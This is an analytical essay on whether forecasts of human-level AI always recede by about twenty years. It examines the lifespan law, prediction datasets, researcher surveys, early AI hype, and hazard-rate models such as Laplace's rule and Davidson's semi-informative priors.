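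Armstrong and Sotala repeated the check in their paper with 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan. Twelve (22 per cent) fell within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. They concluded that the data showed the law was false. This is fair for the "just in time" claim as a general rule, since 43 of the 55 predictions fell outside that window. They did not estimate how many would have fallen in it by chance, so their figure can't show whether a few forecasters followed the law.

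In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts avoided the problem of the window by correlating forecasters' ages with their horizons. The correlation in the cleaned data, as already mentioned, was −0.017. A correlation of −1 would mean that horizons shorten linearly with age, as in the "just in time" column above, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Older forecasters therefore expected AI very slightly sooner, by an amount too small to matter.

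This is the best single piece of public evidence against the lifespan law, but it doesn't rule out a weak effect. The correlation presumably rests on about fifty predictions, since Armstrong and Sotala could find lifespans for only 55. In a sample of that size, chance alone will produce a correlation stronger than 0.28, in either direction, about one time in twenty. If nearly all forecasters followed the law, the effect would have been visible, but it might not have been if only a minority did.

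AI Impacts also allows that some other effect could be hiding the lifespan law. Two such effects are plausible. Young people who choose to work on human-level AI probably do so partly because they think it is near, which would shorten their horizons. Older researchers who lived through the disappointments of the 1980s may have become more cautious, which would lengthen theirs. Both effects would work against the pattern the law predicts, and the correlation shows only the net effect.

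### Technologies that would save the forecaster

Defenders of the law can reply that the tests used the wrong predictions. If the motive is to escape death, it should influence forecasts of technologies that could save the forecaster, which include uploading but not human-level AI by itself. AI Impacts finds this reply plausible and accepts that the law might hold for uploading or the Singularity, even though it probably fails for human-level AI.

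A weakness of this reply is that Maes's colleagues expected uploading to follow almost at once from superhuman AI, so for them a prediction of AI was also a prediction of rescue. Only forecasters who share that belief should show the pattern in their AI dates. The MIRI dataset contains forecasters with and without the belief, but none of the three tests separates them. The tests also don't separate hopeful forecasters from fearful ones, although Kelly's law covers only "favorable" predictions and someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no motive to want it within their lifetime.

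The limited evidence about the Singularity itself gives the defenders little support. Kelly's own list consisted entirely of Singularity predictions, and half of them fell outside even a hundred-year lifespan. In 2011, an online forum where the Singularity was a regular topic surveyed its readers, who had an unusual interest in escaping death. Their median age was 25 and their median date for the Singularity was 2080. An American of 25 could then expect to live about 52 more years, until 2063, so the typical respondent would miss the Singularity by 17 years.

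However, the respondents also gave roughly a one-in-four chance that someone already alive would reach the age of a thousand, so some of them may have expected medicine to keep them alive until 2080. The motive depends on how long forecasters expect to live, and no one asked them that.

### Surveys of researchers since 2016

Better evidence on age has appeared since 2016, though still none on rescue. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than human-level AI. The combined answers gave an even chance of reaching it within 45 years.

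The respondents' median career length was six years, so many of them were probably about thirty and would be about 75 in 45 years. That seems to fit the lifespan law, but a group average can't distinguish a concern with death from any other reason for saying 45 years. Comparing junior and senior researchers is more useful. Grace and colleagues found that seniority, measured in years since starting a PhD, did not predict the answers. In a regression on the logarithm of each person's horizon, the coefficient for seniority was 0.097, with a standard error of 0.131. Senior researchers gave slightly longer horizons, the opposite of what the law requires, but the difference from zero could easily be chance.

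Given the standard error, the results from Grace and colleagues are compatible with anything from a 15 per cent shorter horizon to a 42 per cent longer one for each step on their standardised scale of seniority. Suppose that a step is about eight years. A researcher of 30 who expects to live to 80 has 50 years left, and one of 38 has 42, so the "just in time" law predicts a horizon 16 per cent shorter for the older researcher. That is right at the edge of what the survey can rule out. Most of the respondents were young, and the law predicts only modest differences among young people.

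Other factors affect forecasts far more than any influence of age. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America as undergraduates expected it in 74. Differences in life expectancy are far too small to explain this 44-year gap.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report a similar survey, run mostly in late 2019, in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They asked about a slightly lower target, machines that can together do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They used years since a respondent's first degree as a stand-in for age. Among 289 researchers, the coefficient on this measure was −0.089, with a standard error of 0.077. This time the sign agrees with the lifespan law, but the estimate is little more than one standard error from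 zero, and it shrinks to −0.070 when the regression includes the other variables. In answers to a further round of the researcher survey, in 2022, one reader found almost no relationship between experience and horizon, and the slight trend was in the opposite direction to the one the law predicts.

Maes also suspected that the desire for uploading was mainly male, because pregnancy and birth give women a more concrete experience of making a copy of themselves. If wanting the technology leads people to predict it sooner, men should give shorter horizons than women. The surveys allow a loose check of this. In both, the estimated horizon was longer for men, but the difference was too uncertain to mean anything, as one would expect when more than 90 per cent of the respondents were men.

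Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people who expect AI to be good for the world expect it sooner, which AI Impacts had suggested as a check for wishful thinking in general. Each respondent divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and the researchers turned the answers into a score. Optimists and pessimists gave much the same dates after controlling for the other variables (the score's coefficient was −0.028, with a standard error of 0.123).

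That counts against a simple link between hope and early dates, but Zhang and colleagues warn that their model may have too many variables for the sample size. A linear test would also miss a pattern in which people who expect AI's effects to be either wonderful or terrible expect it sooner than people who think it will change little.

None of these surveys asked respondents whether they thought AI would save their own lives. To test the view directly, researchers would ask forecasters that question, along with their age and how long they expect to live, and check whether predicted horizons shorten with age among those who say yes. Nobody seems to have done this, or to have repeated Maes's comparison for uploading with data that others can check.

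## The view that the record is too thin to show a law

Psychology and lifespans are rival explanations of a regularity that some researchers doubt anyone has shown to exist. The main doubters are Katja Grace and AI Impacts, who corrected and recoded the MIRI dataset. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, mentions the complaint that people always put AI twenty years in the future and calls it weak.

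Grace had other reasons to distrust the forecasts. Few forecasters explained their reasoning, so most of the dates were probably close to gut reactions. The forecasters also seemed to be predicting different events: some meant an almost perfect replica of a person, others software that could undercut a human worker, and a few required consciousness or poetry. A graph that mixes these targets will show a wide spread of dates even if every forecaster is well informed.

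### The column mistaken for a list of experts

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts predict alike relied on a division of the 95 predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Grace looked for this division in the public spreadsheet in 2016 and didn't find it. Eight columns in the spreadsheet recorded how a forecaster had arrived at a date, for example through a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of these columns, "expert authority", was marked for 62 predictions, which left 33. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding was based on an error, and Sotala suggested that this column was the source of the error.

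"Expert authority" appears to have meant that a date depended on an expert's unexplained judgement. The label covered AI researchers who gave a date without reasons and outsiders who relied on what researchers had told them, but not researchers who argued from a model. As a result, the *Life* journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert, while the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel did not. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each had at least one prediction with the label and at least one without it.

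These five account for only a little over a tenth of the data, and Grace saw about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95. The column was therefore related to expertise, but too loosely to support a conclusion about experts. Armstrong and Sotala had actually found that dates resting on expert authority looked much like the other dates. Grace gave that finding little weight either, because whether people explain themselves on a given occasion is probably close to random. Kurzweil's date, for example, hardly changes whether or not he mentions computer hardware.

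Armstrong responded with a new breakdown using four groups that AI Impacts had defined. "AGI researchers" work specifically on artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, while "AI researchers" work on other parts of the field.

| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
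| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but thought that every group except the "others" had a clear tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 54 per cent represents seven predictions and the 13 per cent only one. Even the difference between AGI researchers and AI researchers could be due to chance. If both groups tended to make the same predictions, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six.

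AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* finds that, in predictions made since 2000, the most optimistic AGI researchers gave dates about five years earlier than the most optimistic AI researchers. Among the least optimistic, the gap was at least about sixty years. The median dates were 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for AI researchers and 2101 for the six "others". If these differences are real, they count against the idea that experts and amateurs arrive at their dates by the same psychological process. Some groups may know more, or people may choose to work on AGI because they already think it is near.

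### From 95 predictions to 65

AI Impacts reduced the collection to 65 predictions. It removed duplicates, the results of large surveys that the old dataset had counted as single predictions, and some entries that didn't seem to concern general AI. It also kept only one prediction from anyone who had made several within ten years. Without that rule, a person who said "twenty years" in four interviews in one year could look like four forecasters who agreed. AI Impacts also added a few predictions that the original search had missed.

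Some entries in the old dataset were there only because of how someone had recorded them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a group of people who apparently had three answers to choose from: AI within 70 years, much later, or never. The dataset listed the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and left out the other two, so the 70-year horizon came from the question. The dataset also counted Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 as a prediction, but left out Kapor's bet against it.

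The new coding can include people like Kapor. In place of Armstrong's single "median" date, AI Impacts recorded up to two dates for each person. The first is the year from which the person's statement implies AI is more likely than not to exist, and the second is the year until which it implies AI is more likely than not to be absent. Someone who says "about 2045" gets 2045 for both, while someone who says "not by 2050" gets only the second date, 2050.

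The choice of rule matters most for deadlines. If a coder treats "within thirty years", "within forty years" and "within fifty years" as ranges and takes the midpoints, the horizons are 15, 20 and 25 years, so three different deadlines all fall inside the supposed favourite range. Armstrong judged the phrases case by case, so it is unclear how often this happened. Under the AI Impacts rule, the same phrases give 30, 40 and 50 years, which errs towards dates that are too late. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000, even if they privately expect it in 2040.

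The median date moved only a little. It stayed at 2030 after the cleaning. Under the new coding, it was 2037 for the first year in which AI is predicted to be likely and 2033 for the last year in which it is predicted to be unlikely.

### Comparing early and late predictions

The median horizon in the recoded data is thirty years, counting to the year from which AI is likely. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its horizon, which means later forecasters gave very slightly longer horizons. If forecasters as a group had kept to a fixed date, the horizons should have shortened over the decades. With about sixty predictions, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.13, so the result is close to what a rolling horizon would give.

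A correlation of roughly 0.1 is weaker support for a rolling horizon than it seems. One forecaster predicted in 2012 that AI would arrive in 3012, a date so remote that Grace left it off the graph. That thousand-year horizon, among others mostly measured in decades, could produce such a correlation by itself, and could also hide a real shortening of the other horizons.

A better comparison uses the share of forecasters who expected AI within ten years, within twenty, and so on, because a few extreme dates can't distort these shares. AI Impacts calculated them separately for predictions from before and after 2000. The two sets never differ by more than about 15 percentage points, and chance could easily account for that too. But with only about 18 early predictions and 41 later ones, the gap would have to reach nearly 40 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so forecasters'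 habits could have changed a good deal without this comparison revealing it.

The one sign of change comes from the six predictions made before 1980, all of which had horizons below the thirty-year median. If each had an even chance of falling below it, the probability that all six would do so is

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6 per cent.

That calculation treats the six statements as independent, which is doubtful. Most were by a few founders of the field, who knew one another's work and may have shared a single burst of optimism. Michie's respondents were gloomier than the public forecasters and, according to AI Impacts, no more optimistic than people in most modern surveys. The early statements therefore show only that a handful of prominent people expected AI soon, not that computer scientists of the time generally did.

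The record also has a gap in the middle. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser counted only three published individual predictions between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, so almost nobody in the record could have been saying "twenty years" during those two decades. For all three predictions, the forecasters extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

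Most of the predictions after the gap were made within about twenty years of one another. A reader of *AI timeline predictions* drew lines on Armstrong's graph to connect predictions of the same date, and thought that the forecasters before the gap had clustered around the year 2000, whatever year they were writing in. Turing in 1950 and Good in 1965 both fit that description. If the reader was right, the early forecasters were predicting a fixed date rather than one that stayed a constant number of years ahead.

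The remaining evidence shows a fairly stable spread of horizons around a median of about thirty years, over a short period. This is compatible with a rolling horizon, but it falls short of a law that people always say human-level AI is twenty years away.

### How much clustering chance would give

Some predictions will fall between 15 and 25 years ahead even if nobody has a favourite distance. To decide whether a third of them is a lot, one needs a baseline. A simple choice is to spread the horizons evenly on a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 5 years to 10 is as large as the step from 50 to 100. This probably suits guesses about the distant future, since a forecaster may care about the difference between 5 and 10 years but will rarely distinguish 90 years from 95. If horizons run from 5 to 100 years, the share that falls between 15 and 25 is

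ln(25/15) ÷ ln(100/5) = 0.51 ÷ 3.00 ≈ 17 per cent.

The result depends on the limits and the scale, as these alternatives show:

| Assumed spread of horizons | Share at 15–25 years | Share at 10–25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Even from 5 to 100 years on an ordinary scale | 11% | 16% |
| Even from 5 to 100 years on a logarithmic scale | 17% | 31% |
| Even from 10 to 50 years on a logarithmic scale | 32% | 57% |

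In the original dataset, 36 per cent of predictions were 16 to 25 years ahead, about twice the 17 per cent given in the middle row. That looks like more clustering than chance would produce, but the 95 predictions included repeats by the same people, and the midpoint rule may have moved some deadlines into the range.

Armstrong's figure for the cleaned data is also 36 per cent, but it covers a wider window, 10 to 25 years, so it does not confirm the earlier figure. The baseline for that window, an even logarithmic spread, is 31 per cent (middle row), or 18 of the 58 predictions. About 21 fell inside it, and chance would produce an excess of that size roughly one time in five. AI researchers, at 27 per cent, were slightly below the baseline. Only the AGI researchers and the futurists were clearly above it, and those two groups together made 28 predictions.

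A preference for round numbers would add to the effect. Someone who chooses at random from 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 75 and 100 years will pick a number from 15 to 25 three times in ten.

The bottom row of the table corresponds to a suggestion in Muehlhauser's *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015). Muehlhauser doesn't find the usual form of the "always twenty years" complaint compelling, but takes a weaker version seriously. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to say 10 to 50 years. Less than ten seems too soon when there is no clear path to the technology, and more than fifty seems overconfident unless the forecaster has particular obstacles in mind. People who stayed within those limits and otherwise guessed evenly on a logarithmic scale would name a date 15 to 25 years away about a third of the time, even if they had no preference for twenty.

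Judging by eye from Grace's graph, Muehlhauser thought that the median forecast date had moved about one year later with each calendar year, while staying 10 to 50 years ahead. But 22 per cent of the cleaned predictions were more than 75 years ahead, so that range doesn't describe every forecaster. Muehlhauser proposed checking whether old forecasts of other technologies, such as space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers, followed the same pattern.

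### Who makes predictions, and which ones get recorded

A short horizon in the public record may also reflect who chose to speak. AI Impacts gives several reasons to expect this. People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't hold. A writer who expects AI in a decade has a more urgent story than one who expects it in a century, and publishers probably prefer the urgent story. Experts are best placed to make a credible prediction, but many may have entered the field because they were optimistic about it.

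Another reason is that people who expect AI at a distant date often have no occasion to say so. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and who expect AI in ten different decades of the twenty-first century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest will have no reason to. Suppose they all write in 2000 and their dates are 2005, 2015 and so on up to 2095. The median of all ten is 2050, but a researcher who collects predictions from the books will find only the first five, with a median of 2025. The recorded median is then 25 years away, while the median for all ten writers is 50 years away. If ten more people with the same range of views write about 2070 in 2020, the recorded median will again be 25 years away, which creates a rolling horizon even though nobody habitually predicts AI at that distance.

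Surveys should suffer less from this problem, so AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey answers with the public statements of similar people. Three of the survey medians were later than the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and one was two years earlier. The other three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts estimates the overall difference at between zero and twenty years, or roughly ten.

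The comparison is rough. Alexander Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of it, and some of the ranges are about thirty years wide, so almost any survey result would fall within them. The recorded date for a public statement may also be later than the date the person had in mind, as in the example of the year 3000. In that case the true gap is larger. Optimism among people who join the field affects surveys of that field as well as public statements, so the comparison can't measure it. Still, a ten-year correction would matter, because it would move a cluster at 15 to 25 years to 25 to 35.

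The same objection applies to the people who collected the statements. Muehlhauser points out that three groups account for 46 of the 65 predictions in the cleaned dataset: five forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from Kruel's interviews. MIRI, which paid for the search, had created the website that published most of those interviews, and one of the futurists had co-founded MIRI. Searchers who knew the machine-learning community better might have found quite different predictions. Muehlhauser found several suitable forecasts missing from the dataset, and considers its narrow sources another reason not to draw strong conclusions from its patterns.

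Later collectors have had similar trouble. *Timelines to Transformative AI* gathered individual judgements, starting with a list of well-known people, and the sample leaned heavily in one direction. The collector suspected that this method had favoured people with short timelines, and so looked for people with other views, such as the economist Robin Hanson. That makes a collection more balanced, but the median then depends partly on how many dissenters the collector adds.

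### The hype of 1956 to 1973

Many people who have never seen the MIRI dataset believe in the law because they think AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much. In a 2016 review, Muehlhauser found one period of such hype, from about 1956 to 1973, when some leading researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades, although later writers have often exaggerated what those researchers promised.

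Some early AI researchers were optimistic because they believed that a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else. On that view, a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Others expected to find out within a few years how people think. Both groups misunderstood the problem, and their mistakes explain their optimism without assuming that forecasters tend to pick dates twenty years away.

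By the mid-1970s most researchers had recognised how hard the problem was, and few experts still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Senior researchers openly worried about the hype, and at a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, they introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn of what would follow if expectations rose too high. The wave did end in disappointment, but Muehlhauser reads the disappointed hopes as mostly commercial, so it shouldn't count as a second failed forecast of human-level AI.

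Muehlhauser also asked whether a careful outsider could have avoided the first mistake. After fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, Muehlhauser might well have believed them. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have come closer to the caution of Shannon and Pierce, especially once Dreyfus's 1965 critique was available.

Muehlhauser expected little from Dreyfus's critique, but after reading it he judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. If he is right, the early forecasts had specific faults that readers could have found at the time, and a modern forecast deserves less trust only if it has similar faults. Muehlhauser admits that this is hard to judge now that we know what happened over the next fifty years.

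Muehlhauser's colleague Holden Karnofsky used the review to decide how far to discount current forecasts. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he argued that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could do this without matching people at everything. Karnofsky accepted that researchers had been over-optimistic in at least one period and that he might well have believed them. He discounted AI researchers' claims somewhat because he expected researchers in any field to be too enthusiastic about it. But he didn't think the history of AI forecasts justified discounting their claims much further, because researchers had been fairly circumspect since the 1970s.

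This is a good reply to the charge of repeated false alarms, because one episode involving a few people with shared assumptions can't establish how AI forecasters generally behave. The reply offers less reassurance that the later forecasts are accurate. Forecasts that name no date can't be checked against one, and most of the dates that people had named since 1990 were still in the future when Karnofsky wrote.

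## The view that a constant distance can be a sound forecast

Even if forecasters have predicted for decades that human-level AI is about twenty years away, they could have been reasoning well the whole time. For some kinds of event, the best estimate of the remaining wait stays the same however long people have already waited, so a forecaster who shortened that estimate each year would be making a mistake.

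### Waiting for an atom to decay

The decay of a radioactive atom is such an event. The atom's hazard rate is the chance per year that it decays, given that it hasn't decayed yet. This chance never changes, because atoms don't wear out. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance that the atom survives another *t* years is

*e^(−λt)*.

The median wait is the value of *t* that makes this one half:

*median wait = ln 2 ÷ λ*.

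If human-level AI has a constant 3.5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the median wait is 0.693 ÷ 0.035, or about 20 years. The formula doesn't include the time already waited, so if AI still hasn't arrived after one decade or six, the median remaining wait is still about 20 years. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) uses the statistical term "memoryless" for such waits.

Someone who gave AI a 3.5 per cent chance of arriving each year would have forecast a median date of 1980 in 1960 and 2010 in 1990, a rolling horizon with a slope of 1. Median horizons of 15 and 25 years correspond to hazard rates of 4.6 and 2.8 per cent. Assuming a constant yearly chance isn't absurd if AI depends on a missing insight of the kind Armstrong and Sotala described, since the insight could come in any year.

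The receding date looks like a string of errors to anyone who looks back from a world where AI hasn't arrived. A forecaster in 1960 had to consider other worlds too. The balance is easiest to see with the average of all the possible dates, which is later than the median because a few very long waits pull it up. With a median wait of 20 years, the average wait is about 29, so the average date in 1960 was 1989. Ten years later, one of two things would have happened:

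| By 1970 | Chance, seen from 1960 | New average date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has arrived | 29% | 1965 | 24 years earlier |
| AI has not arrived | 71% | 1999 | 10 years later |

Multiplying each change by its probability gives about seven years in both rows, but in opposite directions, so the two cancel. The predicted date will probably move later, but the average change is zero. Everyone who studies failed predictions of AI is in the situation the second row describes, where AI has not arrived. They would not be asking why AI was always twenty years away if it had arrived in, say, 1965.

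### When nobody knows the rate

Nobody knows the hazard rate of AI, however, and each year without AI is some evidence that the rate is low. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. It assumes that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, and that before the first year every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of no arrival in the next *m* years is a product in which most of the terms cancel:

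*(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)*.

This equals one half when *m* = *n* + 1, so the median wait is one year longer than the time already spent. If the count starts with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the rule gives these dates:

| Year of speaking | Years without AI | Median wait in years | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 10 | 11 | 1977 |
| 1976 | 20 | 21 | 1997 |
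| 1996 | 40 | 41 | 2037 |
| 2012 | 56 | 57 | 2069 |

Under Laplace's rule, the predicted date moves two years later for every year that passes, a slope of 2. The rule therefore justifies a date that recedes faster than time passes, but it gives a horizon of 15 to 25 years only for forecasts made between 1970 and 1980.

The rule also has a technical fault: its answer depends on how time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and finds 11/21, or about 52 per cent. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches one half. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit, in which the chance of no event for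 *t* more years after *T* years without one is *T*/(*T* + *t*). The median further wait then equals the time already spent, which for AI in 2012 was 56 years.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had reached the same median by a different argument. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the moment of his visit, so the visit had a 50 per cent chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's existence. If a quarter of that existence was over, the Wall would stand for another three times its current age, and if three quarters was over, for another third of its current age. Gott told a friend that the Wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it came down after 20.

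In 1993 Gott published a version with a 95 per cent range, from 1/39 of the past duration to 39 times it. Gott reports in *Space Longevity* that the range was right for 94.55 per cent of the 313 world leaders in power on the day the paper appeared. But the top of the range is about 1,500 times the bottom. For AI in 2012, the range was from about a year and a half to nearly 2,200 years. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves granted the method "a grain of truth" but denied that it could predict everything Gott applied it to.

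Ord explains how such a method can be well calibrated and still give poor estimates. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have more time left. A simple estimate based on it is that anything will last as long again as it already has. If someone makes this estimate in every year of a person's life, half the estimates will be too low and half too high, so they are well calibrated, even though a ninety-year-old will not live to 180. The estimate is accurate only for some kinds of wait, including those with an unknown constant hazard rate that has no minimum.

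An unchanging twenty-year horizon does badly on the same test. Suppose AI arrives in 2036, eighty years after Dartmouth. Someone who always predicted that the remaining wait would equal the time since Dartmouth would have given too early a date until 1996 and too late a date afterwards. Someone who always said "twenty years" would have given too early a date until 2016, which is three quarters of the eighty years.

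Ord's analysis also suggests a defence of a constant horizon when the rate is unknown. An atom of unknown type doesn't change as it survives, but the observer learns that it is probably one of the more stable kinds. If the observer is sure that the decay rate is at least some minimum, the estimated rate can fall only towards that minimum. A forecaster certain that the chance of AI was at least 3.5 per cent a year would therefore see the median wait lengthen towards twenty years and level off. But it is hard to see what could have justified that certainty in 1956.

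### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) made the fullest use of this reasoning for AI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for Open Philanthropy. He forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defining it as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. The cost condition makes this stricter than human-level AI. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards heard only how much effort was going into AI research and that it had not yet produced AGI. He asked when this person should expect AGI.

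Laplace's rule gives the person a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, after 64 years without it up to 2020. Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 per cent within ten. In a later article, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, he notes that it would also have given the Gherkin, a London office tower, a 50 per cent chance of collapsing in its first year. People know beforehand that ambitious research takes a long time and that new buildings usually stand.

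Davidson therefore replaces the 50 per cent with a more reasonable first-year chance, 1/*N*. In the simplest version, after *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*) and the median wait is *N* + *n* − 1 years. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2.

To choose *N*, Davidson compared AGI with other kinds of achievement. Scientific and engineering fields took a median of 75 years to reach the 11 major goals on one list. He adjusted for the failures that such a list leaves out and made a cautious estimate of 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that he put the chance of AGI below 1/130 a year. Notable mathematical conjectures had been solved at a rate of about 1/170 a year, though he considered this the least relevant comparison. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and called all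 the arguments for it fairly weak.

| First-year chance | Median wait in 1956 | Median wait in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 65 years | 20% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 163 years | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 363 years | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1,063 years | 1.5% |

A forecaster who expected AGI to be hard learns little from 64 years of failure. If they started with a 1/300 chance in the first year, their yearly chance falls only to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI in the next couple of decades, and that anyone who gives it less than about 5 per cent by 2036 must be relying mainly on a belief that it was always going to take centuries. This is a good answer to people who treat the long wait as proof that AI isn't coming, but it doesn't help those who said "twenty years", because a first-year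 chance of 1/300 would have put AGI centuries away from the start.

With the same central assumptions, Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4 per cent when he counts calendar years to 8 per cent when he counts researchers' working years, and to 15 per cent when he counts the computing power used to develop AI. His overall estimate, which also allowed for the possibility that AGI can never be built, was 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. His median date was therefore at least eighty years away.

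Davidson meant these numbers as a starting point. He deliberately left out all evidence about how close the field is to AGI, which he acknowledges some people consider the most important evidence. A forecaster could start with his figures, look at what AI systems can do, and arrive at twenty years. That estimate would then depend on a judgment of the systems, so arguments about hazard rates could not justify repeating it for sixty years.

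His framework also shows how confident a forecaster must be to keep a horizon constant. One of its settings, the number of "virtual successes", controls how slowly the estimate responds to failure. Suppose two people in 1956 both had a median wait of about 21 years. With one virtual success, the median wait would have grown to 77 years by 2012. With ten, it would have grown only to 25, which is almost a rolling horizon. Davidson thinks ten is far too many for AGI. That number would suit someone who had watched many very similar projects and knew how long they take.

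### Progress against delay

The best defence of a rolling horizon is that research effort grows, and years are a poor measure of effort. If *T* in Sevilla and Erdil's formula is the total research done so far, the median arrival comes when that total has doubled. If the total doubles every twenty years, the median wait is always twenty years, even though nobody knows how difficult the problem is. A commenter on Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued similarly that if the number of people interested in the date of AI grows exponentially, a typical one of them lives about one doubling before AI arrives.

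This defence works only if total effort grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, the total doubles every seven years, so the horizon should be seven years. The growth also has to be steady, but interest in AI slumped in the eighties and nineties and later recovered. Davidson himself counts effort differently, treating each fixed percentage increase in the total as one trial. Steady growth then produces the same number of trials every year, and the horizon still lengthens as the failures add up.

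Progress can also shorten the wait by using up the ways to fail. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied a simple case. A letter has an 80 per cent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. As the searcher opens one empty drawer after another, the chance that the letter is in the desk at all falls, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises:

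| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The writer Gwern posted a transcript of the study, and argued in *Hope function* that checking each year for AI has the same structure. He thought this "defuses a common scoffing criticism" of past forecasts. Suppose someone in 2000 gave AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving in the next hundred years, spread evenly, and a 10 per cent chance of never arriving. Their median wait would be 56 years. If 2050 came without AI, they should still think it 82 per cent likely to arrive by 2100, and their median wait would be 31 years. Over those 50 years the horizon would have shrunk, but the predicted date would have moved 25 years, from 2056 to 2081, a slope of one half.

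Falk and colleagues gave 61 students the desk problem and a similar one about waiting for a bus. None of the students asked for numerical probabilities in the desk problem got them right. Many kept one of the two probabilities constant as the search went on, and some explained that it was like tossing a coin. They had learned that past tosses don't affect the next one, and they applied this to a desk, where each empty drawer does change the probabilities. Forecasters who keep saying "twenty years" could be making the same mistake without having thought about hazard rates.

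Delay should lengthen a forecaster's horizon, and visible progress should shorten it. For the horizon to stay flat over several decades, these two effects would have to cancel almost exactly through both booms and slumps, and nothing guarantees that they will. When progress surprises people, they can shorten their horizons quickly. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (If Anyone Builds It) reports that the forecast date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023.

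### One chance in eight

A constant hazard rate also makes a prediction about the past. If a twenty-year median had been right from 1956 onwards, the chance of reaching 2016 without AI was one half for each of three successive twenty-year periods:

(1/2)³ = 1/8.

Other horizons give other chances:

| Median wait, held constant since 1956 | Hazard rate per year | Chance of no AI by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
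| 15 years | 4.6% | 6% |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 25% |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 44% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 66% |

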